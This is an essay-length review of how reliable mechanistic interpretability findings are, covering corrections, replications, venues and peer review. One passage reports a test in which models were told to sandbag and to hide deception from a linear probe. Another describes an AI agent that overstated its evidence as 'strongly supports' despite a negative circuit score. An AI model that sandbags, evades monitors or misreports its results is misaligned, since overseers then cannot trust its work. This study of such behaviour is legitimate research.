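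*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper published in June 2026, traces the spread of frequencies to the choice of transform. Multiplication becomes addition if one first takes logarithms, and whole numbers on a clock with a prime number of hours have a version of these. With 7 hours, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and the logarithm of 6 is 3. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add 2 and 3 to get 5, and the number whose logarithm is 5 is 5. (Ordinary arithmetic agrees, since 12 is 5 more than 7.)

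A wave that is smooth in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 looks irregular in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so the usual Fourier transform needs many frequencies to describe it. When the 2026 researchers used the Fourier transform for multiplication instead, the embeddings became sparse, the neurons grouped cleanly by frequency, and the network appeared to be adding logarithms.

The 2024 measurement was correct, but the algorithm no longer seems messier. This correction took 28 months, although Chughtai and colleagues had argued in 2023 that researchers should analyse each group using its own representations. The non-zero numbers on such a clock form a group under multiplication, so following that advice would have led researchers to the right transform from the beginning. However, the new account is only a few months old and has not yet faced the kind of scrutiny that the clock did.

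### Wrong, too general, or one description among several

Two of the six claims were wrong in a fairly straightforward way. One was that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly, but the representation is linear. The other was that successful editing confirmed where GPT models store facts, which it did not. In both cases, the researchers took a successful experiment as support for something it hadn't tested.

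The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning was too general. It holds for small models and one measure of in-context learning, but researchers lost confidence in it when they studied larger models and used a different measure.

The permutation networks belong in the third group, since representations and cosets both describe the individual neurons correctly. So does modular multiplication, where the spread of frequencies is an accurate description in unhelpful terms. The clock has changed groups. In 2023 it looked too general, and in 2025 it became either one implementation of a shared algorithm or a mistaken account of the middle step. This history is a reason to be careful with the word "refuted", because later work may overturn the refutation too.

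None of the original papers appears to have been retracted, and none of the later papers mentions a retraction of the work it corrects. This is unsurprising, since journals and conferences normally reserve retraction for misconduct or unreliable results, and most of these measurements still stand. Without a retraction, someone who finds one of the original papers today may see nothing on it to indicate that the interpretation has changed.

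There is a good case that these corrections show the field is working well. Published challenges to four of the six claims appeared within a year. The challengers could often reuse the original code, models or set-up, and they were on friendly terms with the original researchers. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. If Chughtai and colleagues had waited until they could explain everything, the later groups would have had nothing to correct, and the fuller account might have taken longer to find.

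There is also a strong case that at least some of the errors were avoidable. With little effort, researchers could have used separate probes for the two players' turns, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, and applied the right transform for multiplication. All of these checks were possible at the time. The right check is easier to name afterwards, and a careful team might have spent weeks on others that revealed nothing. But the researchers could also have worded their conclusions more cautiously without running any more experiments. They used "fully reverse engineer" and "confirm" to describe evidence that was only consistent with the proposed mechanism. The graded table for induction heads shows that a team can publish an ambitious idea and still tell readers which parts of it to doubt.

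This list includes only claims that someone checked. Four of the six concern toy networks, where a researcher can often try every possible input. The permutation task has only 14,400 possible inputs, yet three groups took 20 months to agree on what the individual neurons were doing. Stander and colleagues found it extremely hard to be confident of their conclusions, even though the problem was small and well understood. Companies' private models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, are far larger, and outsiders can't download and test them.

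## Do headline results hold up when other groups repeat them?

Outsiders can't examine Claude 3.5 Haiku directly, but they can look for the same mechanisms in models with public weights. Several groups have done this with Anthropic's best-known findings. They often reproduce the effect but find that it supports a narrower claim than the original.

### Three ways to repeat a finding

A researcher who reruns the original team's code on the original model learns whether the code produces the published numbers. She may also notice choices that the paper doesn't mention. But rerunning the code won't reveal a mistake in it, because the mistake will produce the same numbers again.

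If a researcher writes new code from a paper's description and runs it on the same model, a different result may point to a bug in the original code or to a setting that the paper left out. This takes much longer than rerunning the original code, and the bug may be in her own code.

A researcher repeating a study can also test its claim on another model. Success shows that the finding is more general than the original evidence could establish, but failure is harder to interpret because the claim may be wrong or the models may work differently.

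*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) combines these approaches. The original study asked how a language model chooses between a fact it has learned and a false statement in the prompt. Its code was public but spread across several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The second team tidied the code and reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that individual attention heads specialised much less.

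Terms for repeating a study vary, so readers have to check what a team repeated. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, from an information retrieval conference, uses "replicability" when a different team uses the same set-up and "reproducibility" when a different team uses a different set-up. Nguyen's "results reproducibility", in which a new implementation gives similar values, would probably count as replicability there.

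When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can test claims about its internals only on other models. Suppose a researcher thinks a claim about Claude has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, a careful repeat would succeed 95 per cent of the time on Claude but only half the time on a small open model. If it is false, assume both repeats would fail. A failure on Claude would cut her confidence to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or 17 per cent, while a failure on the small model would cut it only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67 per cent.

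### Dictionary learning and crosscoders

In October 2023 Anthropic reported using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find thousands of readable features in a one-layer transformer. Later that month Neel Nanda trained SAEs on a different one-layer model, found readable features too, and released the SAEs with his code. Other groups have since used SAEs to find readable features in larger open models, including the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models in earlier sections.

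The basic observation held up well, but the repeats gave less support to what people hoped it meant. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fitted to random networks can score about as well for interpretability as those fitted to trained networks, and two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may share fewer than half of their features. Repeating the original experiment once would not have revealed either problem.

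Faithfully repeating a crosscoder study could reproduce an error along with the result. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models at once, such as a base model (trained only to predict text) and the chat model made from it. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, researchers call the feature chat-only and may conclude that chat training created it.

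Anthropic introduced this method in October 2024. An index of forum posts, *Transformer Circuits*, lists an open-source replication dated 27 October, and this too sorted features into shared and model-specific groups. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues traced many of the chat-only features to the training loss. For a single feature, with true amounts *b* in the base model and *c* in the chat model, the crosscoder chooses reconstructed amounts *y* to minimise

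(b − y_b)² + (c − y_c)² + λ(y_b + y_c).

The crosscoder applies the penalty that caused shrinkage in ordinary SAEs twice, once for each model. Each reconstructed strength comes out λ/2 too low, or at zero if subtracting λ/2 would make it negative. With λ = 1, a feature with a strength of 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed at 4.5 and 0, so it looks chat-only although the base model has it too. A real crosscoder has to fit many inputs at once, so the cut-off is less sharp. It can also give a concept its own feature in the chat model while reconstructing the same concept in the base model from several other features.

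Minder and colleagues got fewer false chat-only features when they replaced the sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder loss with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations. Some features, including several related to refusing requests, still looked specific to the chat model. Different groups using the original loss could have agreed with one another and all made the same mistake.

### Planning a rhyme

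Lindsey and colleagues supported their account of rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting one for "green". They tried this at each token of the prompt, and it changed the final word only at the line break between the couplet's two lines. In a separate test on 25 random poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

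Anthropic later helped to release an open-source tool that lets outsiders draw attribution graphs for some open models. In August 2025, researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic, published a joint review of circuit research on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen then reported planned rhymes in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with a stronger signal in the larger ones. The result held up on new models, but the team was not fully independent, because Ameisen had also worked on the original studies.

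Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four smaller models, of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and got a different result. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme he tried, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, right next to where the rhyme would appear. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

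A push towards the next word would produce this pattern without any planning. Random features also had their largest effect at the last position, though that effect was far weaker.

Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models nothing to plan. So Jacopin had them write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, he injected "around". With the intervention, 703 of 720 samples began with "around", compared with none without it, but the rhyme six words later did not change to match. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's own rhyme.

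He had decided beforehand to count every line whose last word rhymed with the injected one, and the count rose from 21 to 38 of the 720. But some of those lines just repeated "around". When he left out every line containing the word, the count fell from 17 to 0. He made this correction after seeing the data and labelled it exploratory.

He may also have injected the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed poem, whereas Jacopin looked for features that push the output towards rhyming words, and these may not include features that represent a plan. He therefore ran a test that doesn't use features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and patched the entire residual stream at the line break from one poem into the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, and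 the test could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines. This is his best evidence, though it comes from one model. Small models don't need to store the rhyme at the line break, since they can look back at the word they must rhyme with.

Jacopin thinks small models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, and that planning may appear somewhere above 2.6 billion parameters, so he doesn't claim to have refuted the Claude result. His view fits what Hanna and Ameisen found, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it on Claude. He says he reproduced the shape of the published curve, which he doesn't consider the same as reproducing the circuit.

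Missing details made the repeat harder. Lindsey and colleagues did not report a steering strength, and the best strength in the open models ranged from 1 to 25. In one model, swapping the injected feature for another candidate raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. A repeat with a poor choice of strength or feature would have looked like a failure. The repeat also had a bug. Code behind Jacopin's earlier work had read activations from the wrong point in the network, so it reported rhyme features as active when their true activations were exactly zero.

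### Asking a model about an injected thought

In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. He added the direction for a concept, such as oceans, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time.

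This experiment is easy to repeat on open models. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports the same 20 per cent success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but success fell sharply on closely related questions. The model could still judge the strength of an injection much better than chance.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used two of the largest open models and 821 concepts, compared with Lindsey's 50. The first two rows give the rate, in per cent, at the best layer, averaged over injection strengths.

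| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it detected an injection | 53.9 | 31.7 |
| Also named the right concept | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| False alarms with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" (%) | 74.8 | 21.3 |

The effect is clearly present, but the reported rates slightly overstate it because they exclude incoherent answers and the Llama strengths at which detection never reached 25 per cent. The control trials produced no false alarms, but there were so few of them that the true false alarm rates could still be about 9 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama.

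The wrong guesses suggest that the models detected something odd without identifying it. If they had access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it, but they were common, concrete words. Qwen gives "apple" a 97 per cent probability when asked just to name a word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it named the right concept far less often, which suggests that the steering had been putting the word into the answer. They did not run this test on Llama.

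They also asked steered models questions whose answer should always be no. At one layer and strength, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they trusted, it answered yes to the real question more often than this. At many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

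*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post covering 14 open models, suggests an explanation that doesn't require introspection. Injection seems to make models less certain about any yes-or-no question, so a confident "no" drifts towards "yes". The post compares the shift on the detection question with the shift on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. The average difference across all the models was almost exactly zero, but individual differences ranged from +4.14 logits in one Qwen model to −2.83 in another, so the average is a poor guide to any single model.

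The post's better test asked about one concept while injecting another. A model that could tell what had been injected should say yes more readily when the two matched, but none of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results. The studies disagree about whether models detect an injection at all. In the post, injection pushed models towards yes on plain factual questions, while it pushed the two models Lederman and Mahowald tested towards no. The studies used different prompts and measured at different points in the network, so settling the disagreement would require running both sets of questions on the same models.

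Lindsey had also found that when Claude models copy an unrelated sentence, they represent a word more strongly if told to think about it than if told not to. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker effect in that model. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* extends the finding to 14 open models, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. These successful repeats weaken the most interesting interpretation, that the models are reflecting on their own thoughts, because the smallest ones probably are not. The researchers suspect that the instruction just marks some tokens as worth attending to.

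The second study also tested whether a model could use this control to hide from a monitor. The researchers told two Qwen models to answer badly on purpose and to suppress any sign of deception. The models answered badly as told, but the instruction to suppress signs of deception did not lower the score of a linear probe for deception.

### Who does the repeating

Much of this replication work comes from students, people on short fellowships and individuals with modest equipment. Jacopin ran everything on one consumer graphics card, and the Gemma post was a course project. Open tools make this possible, including TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing the activations of many open models, and Neuronpedia, which lets people look up features without training anything.

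Second Look Research is the most organised attempt to replicate AI safety papers. Its founding essay, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, argues that nobody had systematically verified empirical AI safety papers. The group writes each experiment from scratch as the paper describes it, checks whether the results match, and then looks for weaknesses such as poor baselines or effects limited to one family of models. It chooses papers by how influential they are, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail, how recent they are and how hard they are to repeat. In early 2026 it was still looking for a full-time co-founder, according to *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*, and it ran a fellowship that summer.

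The founder expected most repeats to confirm the paper with "0-2 extremely minor issues", and the first results roughly fit. The 14-model study of internal control came from this fellowship. Another team repeated a study of how adversarial attacks exploit superposition in toy networks and confirmed all three main claims, but found that the released code lacked a setting that the paper described. These are only a few papers, and the group picked them, so they can't show how reliable the literature is.

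A commenter on the essay asked for an example of a recent, fairly important paper whose flaws had gone unnoticed long enough to waste other people's work. The founder cited a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors had later called parts of it misleading. Another commenter suggested that AI companies already repeat important results internally. If they do, outsiders rarely see the results, so this repetition doesn't help them.

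Repeating a study carefully can take months and rarely makes a researcher's career, but the rewards are growing. In 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, invited papers that confirm earlier results, and the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a reproducibility challenge that welcomed negative results. Jacopin submitted an early version of his study to the workshop. A reviewer asked how small an effect the study could detect, so he ran a larger experiment, which showed that "around" was appearing at the start of the line.

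AI systems may make studies easier to repeat. *Mechanist* (2026) describes one that attempted to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers and scored 87.2 per cent for using the right data. That score measures how faithfully the system worked, not how many of the papers held up. Someone also has to check the conclusions these systems reach. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an AI agent that repeated the indirect object study and wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the conclusion, although its circuit's performance was −4.2 per cent.

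No one appears to have systematically counted how many mechanistic interpretability findings others have tried to repeat, or how many held up. Lan and colleagues point out that much of the evidence is in blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which will disappear. Even a complete list of reported attempts would give a skewed failure rate, because researchers tend to repeat findings that are famous, suspicious or easy to test, and someone who confirms a result in an afternoon may never mention it.

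## Where are findings published, and who checks them?

A check on a finding helps other researchers only if they hear about it, which depends on where people in the field publish. Much of the best-known work in mechanistic interpretability never went through a journal or conference. Researchers posted it on their own websites or on forums, where others may check it thoroughly, briefly or not at all.

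### Distill and its Circuits thread

Distill, an online machine learning journal launched in 2017, tried to make peer review public. It kept each article on GitHub, a site that records every change to a project's files, and reviewers discussed it there. Distill (2018) reported that readers could follow these discussions and that some sent in corrections after publication. Its volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours on one article. They worried that their standards encouraged authors to hold back results until the work was very mature, which might be bad for the field.

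The Circuits thread, which opened in 2020 with *Zoom In*, was an experiment in publishing earlier. Distill invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, along with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and asked readers to treat the content as "early stage exploratory research". Anyone could join the thread's chat channel, suggest an article or ask for a small project. People who had written earlier articles decided what to include, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. These reviewers knew the subject well, but their own work relied on its assumptions. The thread's suggested citation lists only nine participants.

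The journal Distill stopped publishing in July 2021 and no longer accepts submissions. Its editors blamed burnout, caused partly by the conflict between spending weeks helping authors and then having to accept or reject their papers (Distill, 2021). They had also come to doubt journal-led peer review. They accepted that it can filter out unreliable results and give junior researchers feedback, but they weren't sure how many errors it catches. In their experience, reviewers worked far harder on papers that mattered to the community, particularly when others would see the review as a scientific contribution. They concluded that most authors should publish their own work and that reviewers should concentrate on controversial and important papers. Distill was one small journal, but its editors had tried harder than most to make review work.

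### Anthropic's own website

Chris Olah, who helped to draft that statement, was soon publishing this way himself. Since December 2021, Anthropic has published its interpretability papers on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to the home page, the team would previously have submitted such work to Distill. Anthropic shows drafts of some papers to reviewers and publishes comments from outsiders and from the authors, sometimes long after the paper. Because readers might miss the late comments, Anthropic listed recent ones in its January 2024 update. These comments can be valuable, but no independent editor decides whether a paper appears.

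The site's *Circuits Updates* are less finished. Anthropic's June 2026 update still opened with a request, in the same words as in 2024, to read it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some notes add more specific warnings. In January 2024, the team listed features from an eight-layer model, said it was only moderately confident in its labels, and compared them to a biologist's field notes. It also said it had looked mainly for safety-relevant features, so the list was not a random sample. These warnings are more useful than the general one because readers learn which claims to doubt.

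The same update introduced ghost grads, a method for training SAEs. Some SAE features never activate, and these dead features waste computing power. Ghost grads adds a term to the training loss that pushes dead features towards explaining what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The team said this worked significantly better than its earlier method of resampling dead features.

In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had made its code treat every feature as dead at the start of training. The SAEs trained better with the bug than without it. The team also narrowed its claim, saying that ghost grads was a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that other changes to its training had superseded several of its earlier improvements. It left ghost grads out of the training recipe it published in April, because by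 then fewer than 1 per cent of features were dying without it. Both original notes on ghost grads now carry a notice that the team's views have changed.

The team doesn't add these notices consistently. The February 2024 page has them above two of its notes but not above the note dismissing the tanh penalty, even though the team's training recipe included that penalty by January 2025.

A correction notice can be important to someone copying a method. Anthropic's January 2025 update has a notice saying that an earlier version of the page gave the range for an SAE's starting weights as ±1/n, when it should have been ±1/√n, where *n* is the number of input dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the wrong range is 64 times too narrow.

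### Does the word "preliminary" survive citation?

Ghost grads spread beyond Anthropic, and an open-source library for training SAEs added support for the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which posts informal progress reports on the Alignment Forum, repeated the work and found that ghost grads did worse than resampling. Later in 2024, Anthropic confirmed that two newer kinds of SAE did better than its standard ones, and mentioned a variant of ghost grads that it had not yet implemented.

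Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger warning in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the note that introduced crosscoders (SAEs fitted to several sets of activations at once). They wrote that the work was below the quality and rigour of the team's full papers. They called their comparisons between models "very preliminary" and said that the method produced many features they didn't understand.

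Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues followed up in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, another of Anthropic's informal notes, by investigating the features that appeared in only one of the two models. These features tended to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things. Julian Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). With the original kind of loss, they found 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but they traced many of these to the loss itself.

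Other researchers used the method without repeating the warning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through snapshots of a model taken during training. Its introduction cites the 2024 note as the source of the method without mentioning that the note was preliminary. Researchers can reasonably borrow a method without relying on its first results, but the warning is relevant here because comparing snapshots is much like comparing a base model with a chat model. If the training loss wrongly shrank a feature to zero in an early snapshot, the feature would seem to emerge later than it did. A reader who knew of the warning would be more likely to check for this.

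A third note, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also had the lab-meeting label. A forum post, *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing*, introduces the technique as "a novel way" of tracking features and doesn't repeat the label. The post adapts the technique to a small model, in an experiment that takes under an hour on one graphics card, and reports that it worked there too.

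Three notes are too few to show how often caveats are lost when a note is cited, but the citation format makes them easy to lose. A reference such as "Lindsey et al., 2024" looks the same whether it points to a finished paper or to remarks meant for a lab meeting. Authors could fix this by writing "in a preliminary note" when they cite one.

### Forums, preprints and conferences

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers post their work. Posts can go up as soon as they are written, and comments appear below them. arXiv is a repository where most machine learning papers appear as preprints, before peer review or instead of it. The table compares these venues with the others and gives approximate waiting times.

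| Venue | Who checks the work first | Wait | How readers learn of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill, until 2021 | Editors and reviewers | Often long | Public record of changes |
| Transformer Circuits papers | Colleagues and readers of drafts | Up to the authors | Notices and comments on the page |
| *Circuits Updates* | The team | Weeks | Notices on some notes |
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Whoever the author asks | None | Comments, or edits by the author |
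| arXiv | Moderators, who do not review the science | Days | Numbered versions |
| Workshops | A few reviewers, usually quickly | Weeks | Seldom, unless through a later paper |
| Large conferences | Usually three or more anonymous reviewers | About four months | Seldom, unless through a later paper |

Researchers cite work from all of these venues. Formal papers cite causal scrubbing, for instance, as a forum post.

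Public discussion has sometimes found problems quickly. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, accepted the original Othello-GPT paper, but Neel Nanda corrected it in a post within months. When he repeated Anthropic's first large SAE study in 2023, he noticed that the many features that almost never activated had nearly identical input weights, even across random seeds. Four months later Anthropic published a likely explanation, that the sparsity penalty had killed these features before they came to represent anything useful.

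Lan and colleagues describe a comment on a 2022 LessWrong post by the team that discovered the indirect object circuit. The commenter had tested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the model's original score, a less favourable result than the published 87 per cent, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. ICLR published the team's paper on the circuit in 2023, and the circuit failed strict tests that Shi and colleagues ran in 2024.

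At least four of the six prominent claims that later work weakened or contradicted had passed peer review at a major conference, including those about Othello-GPT and about where language models store facts. ICML, another large conference, accepted both of the conflicting papers on permutation networks. Reviewers could hardly have caught most of these problems, because showing them took new experiments. But even without running any code, a reviewer could have objected that successfully editing a fact doesn't show where the model stores it.

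These cases don't show that comments work better than peer review. When a reviewer finds a fatal error, the paper may never appear, so the public sees mostly the errors that reviewers missed. On forums, the public sees the errors that commenters caught, while the ones they missed go unnoticed. Reviewers also improve papers, as one did by asking Jacopin how small an effect his rhyming study could detect. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so somebody could count how often reviewers of interpretability papers caught real mistakes.

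*An alignment journal features and policies*, a forum post by the founders of a planned journal, argues that a few popular forum posts get close scrutiny while most get no expert review. It describes conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated, and workshops as poor filters. The founders have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives to their journal, but their description of forums fits the examples above, which all concern famous results.

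### Continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues propose a system in which researchers would keep reviewing work after publication. They say they are not criticising how the field has operated. They think a new field benefits from starting out flexible, and that exploration should be the norm because it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice. They also credit open online communities with driving many of the field's advances. But they think researchers have now learnt enough to begin setting some standards.

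Their proposal starts with a website for results too small for a paper, such as negative results, partial experiments, failed replications and objections to a single plot. Each result would have a page with its code and data that other people could extend, and the site would record who contributed what. They cite a Twitter discussion of SAEs trained on random networks, in which Samuel Marks wrote, "In fact, this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" A researcher planning the same experiment would have had trouble finding the earlier attempts.

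Researchers would then turn lessons from the website into guidelines. Anyone could propose one, and others would argue for or against it by linking to experiments. The guidelines would set minimum requirements. The community would revise them and drop any that nobody could justify.

Lan and colleagues describe an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. Researchers claim to have used activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors repeat the main experiments with new seeds and similar prompts and get the same results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components no longer seem to matter.

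This can happen because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the model can answer "urgent", "non-urgent" or "unclear", with logits of 1, 2 and 2. A patch that lowers the logit for "unclear" to 0 raises the probability of "urgent" from 16 to 24 per cent, but the logit for "non-urgent" is still 1 higher than the logit for "urgent". Rerunning the study would not have revealed this, but a guideline on metrics would have prompted the auditors to check for it.

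Lan and colleagues also want a record of what each claim depends on. A researcher could click on a claim to see the experiments and assumptions behind it, then click on those too. If one of them failed, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. The system might have alerted the researchers who kept using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit after Hase and colleagues questioned the practice. Lan and colleagues suggest that software could also estimate how likely each claim is to be true, but they want humans to make the final judgement. They accept that people will disagree about what a claim depends on, so researchers could keep their own versions of the record.

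### Attention, incentives and false assurance

The website would need many people to review other people's small results. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users yet, and that checking work brings little prestige. They hope researchers will build public portfolios of reviews that count towards their careers, as programmers do with code on GitHub. Distill's history is a reason for doubt, since its reviews were public too and its editors still burned out. But the editors spent much of their time improving diagrams and prose, which a site for small results could skip.

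The founders of the alignment journal want to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a review. They expect to spend about $3,000 on each paper, which they estimate is 1.5 to 6 per cent of the cost of producing a typical American research paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper would write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, so that readers would see more than the decision to accept it. In a trial at a 2025 conference, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond afterwards.

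According to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal will show submissions under review on its home page, where researchers can offer to review them. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. *An Alignment Journal* says the journal will initially favour conceptual and theoretical work, so it may not help much with experimental interpretability at first.

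Rewards can also distort reviewing. Lan and colleagues want reviewers to build reputations as users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The journal's founders point to Stack Overflow as a warning, because it has repeatedly had to change its rewards to stop people gaming them. A reputation system might also draw reviewers to famous papers, which already get the most scrutiny.

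A paper could also satisfy a checklist and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues warn against this false sense of rigour and want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. Their paper opens with the dispute over permutation networks, in which Chughtai and colleagues had already run the kind of causal test that the proposed guidelines call for. Nobody could have put the decisive experiment on a checklist before Stander and colleagues thought of cosets. A checklist would be more useful for catching known faults, such as failing to run an SAE analysis on a random network.

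Lan and colleagues also reply to the objection that methods change too quickly for standards to be worth writing. They expect general approaches such as patching and steering to last, even as particular techniques are replaced. A guideline on how to use ghost grads would have been out of date within three months, but Zhang and Nanda's 2023 advice on metrics for activation patching is still useful.

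One of their precedents, MIAME, suggests an easier place to start. This 2001 standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once lists what researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat the work. An equivalent for interpretability might cover the number of prompts tried, the type of ablation, the random seeds and the code. Authors who had kept notes could meet it in an afternoon, and readers would be less likely to mistake a list of settings for certification that the finding is true.

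## What do critics from language processing and explainable AI object to, and what is the reply?

Some of the checks that reviewers might write into guidelines are older than mechanistic interpretability's work on language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside neural networks since about 2016, and researchers in explainable AI had been finding faults in their own methods for years. When mechanistic interpretability turned to language models in 2021, many researchers in both groups thought the field was relearning what they already knew.

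### An earlier dispute about attention

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that current research often reinvents NLP's methods and repeats its debates, such as the one over correlation and causation. One earlier debate was about attention weights. In 2019 many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, so the activation for each word also carried information about its neighbours. An attention layer gave each word a weight, and the model classified the text using the weighted average of the activations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and took the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

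Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should give different predictions. They ranked the words in film reviews by attention and again by gradient. The rank correlation was 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of a little over two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. In a simpler model that doesn't mix information between words, the correlation was about 0.65.

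Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative attention weights. In one scathing review, the model had highlighted "waste" and given a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced the same score.

Alternative weights that barely change the prediction are easy to find because the model's raw score is a weighted average, Σ αₜsₜ, where αₜ is the weight on word *t* and sₜ is the score that word's activation would give alone. Suppose three words have raw scores of −4, −4.5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.018, 0.011 and 0.007 that the review is positive. The probability then stays between 0.007 and 0.018 whatever the weights are.

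Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and replaced them, separately for each review, with weights that no trained model had produced. They also argued that attention offers one explanation among several, so finding another explanation does not refute it.

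Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed checks. When they forced the model to weight every word equally, its score for sorting baseball posts from hockey posts dropped only from 0.942 to 0.934. The dataset therefore couldn't help settle whether attention explains predictions, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained eight models with different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the seed alone changed the attention weights considerably, which made it less surprising that Jain and Wallace had found very different weights that gave nearly the same predictions.

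Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. They also trained whole models to attend differently from the original while making similar predictions, and tested those models' attention weights in the same way. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

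| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

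The original weights helped on every dataset, and the alternatives were usually much worse, though they did just as well on the anaemia dataset. So the weights pick out useful words, but this doesn't establish that the original model relied on those words in the way a heatmap suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that both sides of the attention debate had assumed a narrow definition, on which an explanation identifies the input words that mattered most. It argued that anyone who wanted such an explanation should use saliency methods, which were designed to provide it. But some saliency methods had already failed tests on randomised networks. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged that the attention debate was unlikely to be resolved soon.

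Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since had much the same arguments. Makelov and colleagues and their critics disagreed about whether an intervention can reveal what a network does if it causes a change that would never occur in the network on its own. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations that passed the same causal tests. Some of the older warnings were specific enough that heeding them could have saved time. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work from 2018 in which probing methods seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues published a comparable result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025.

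### Is causal intervention the difference?

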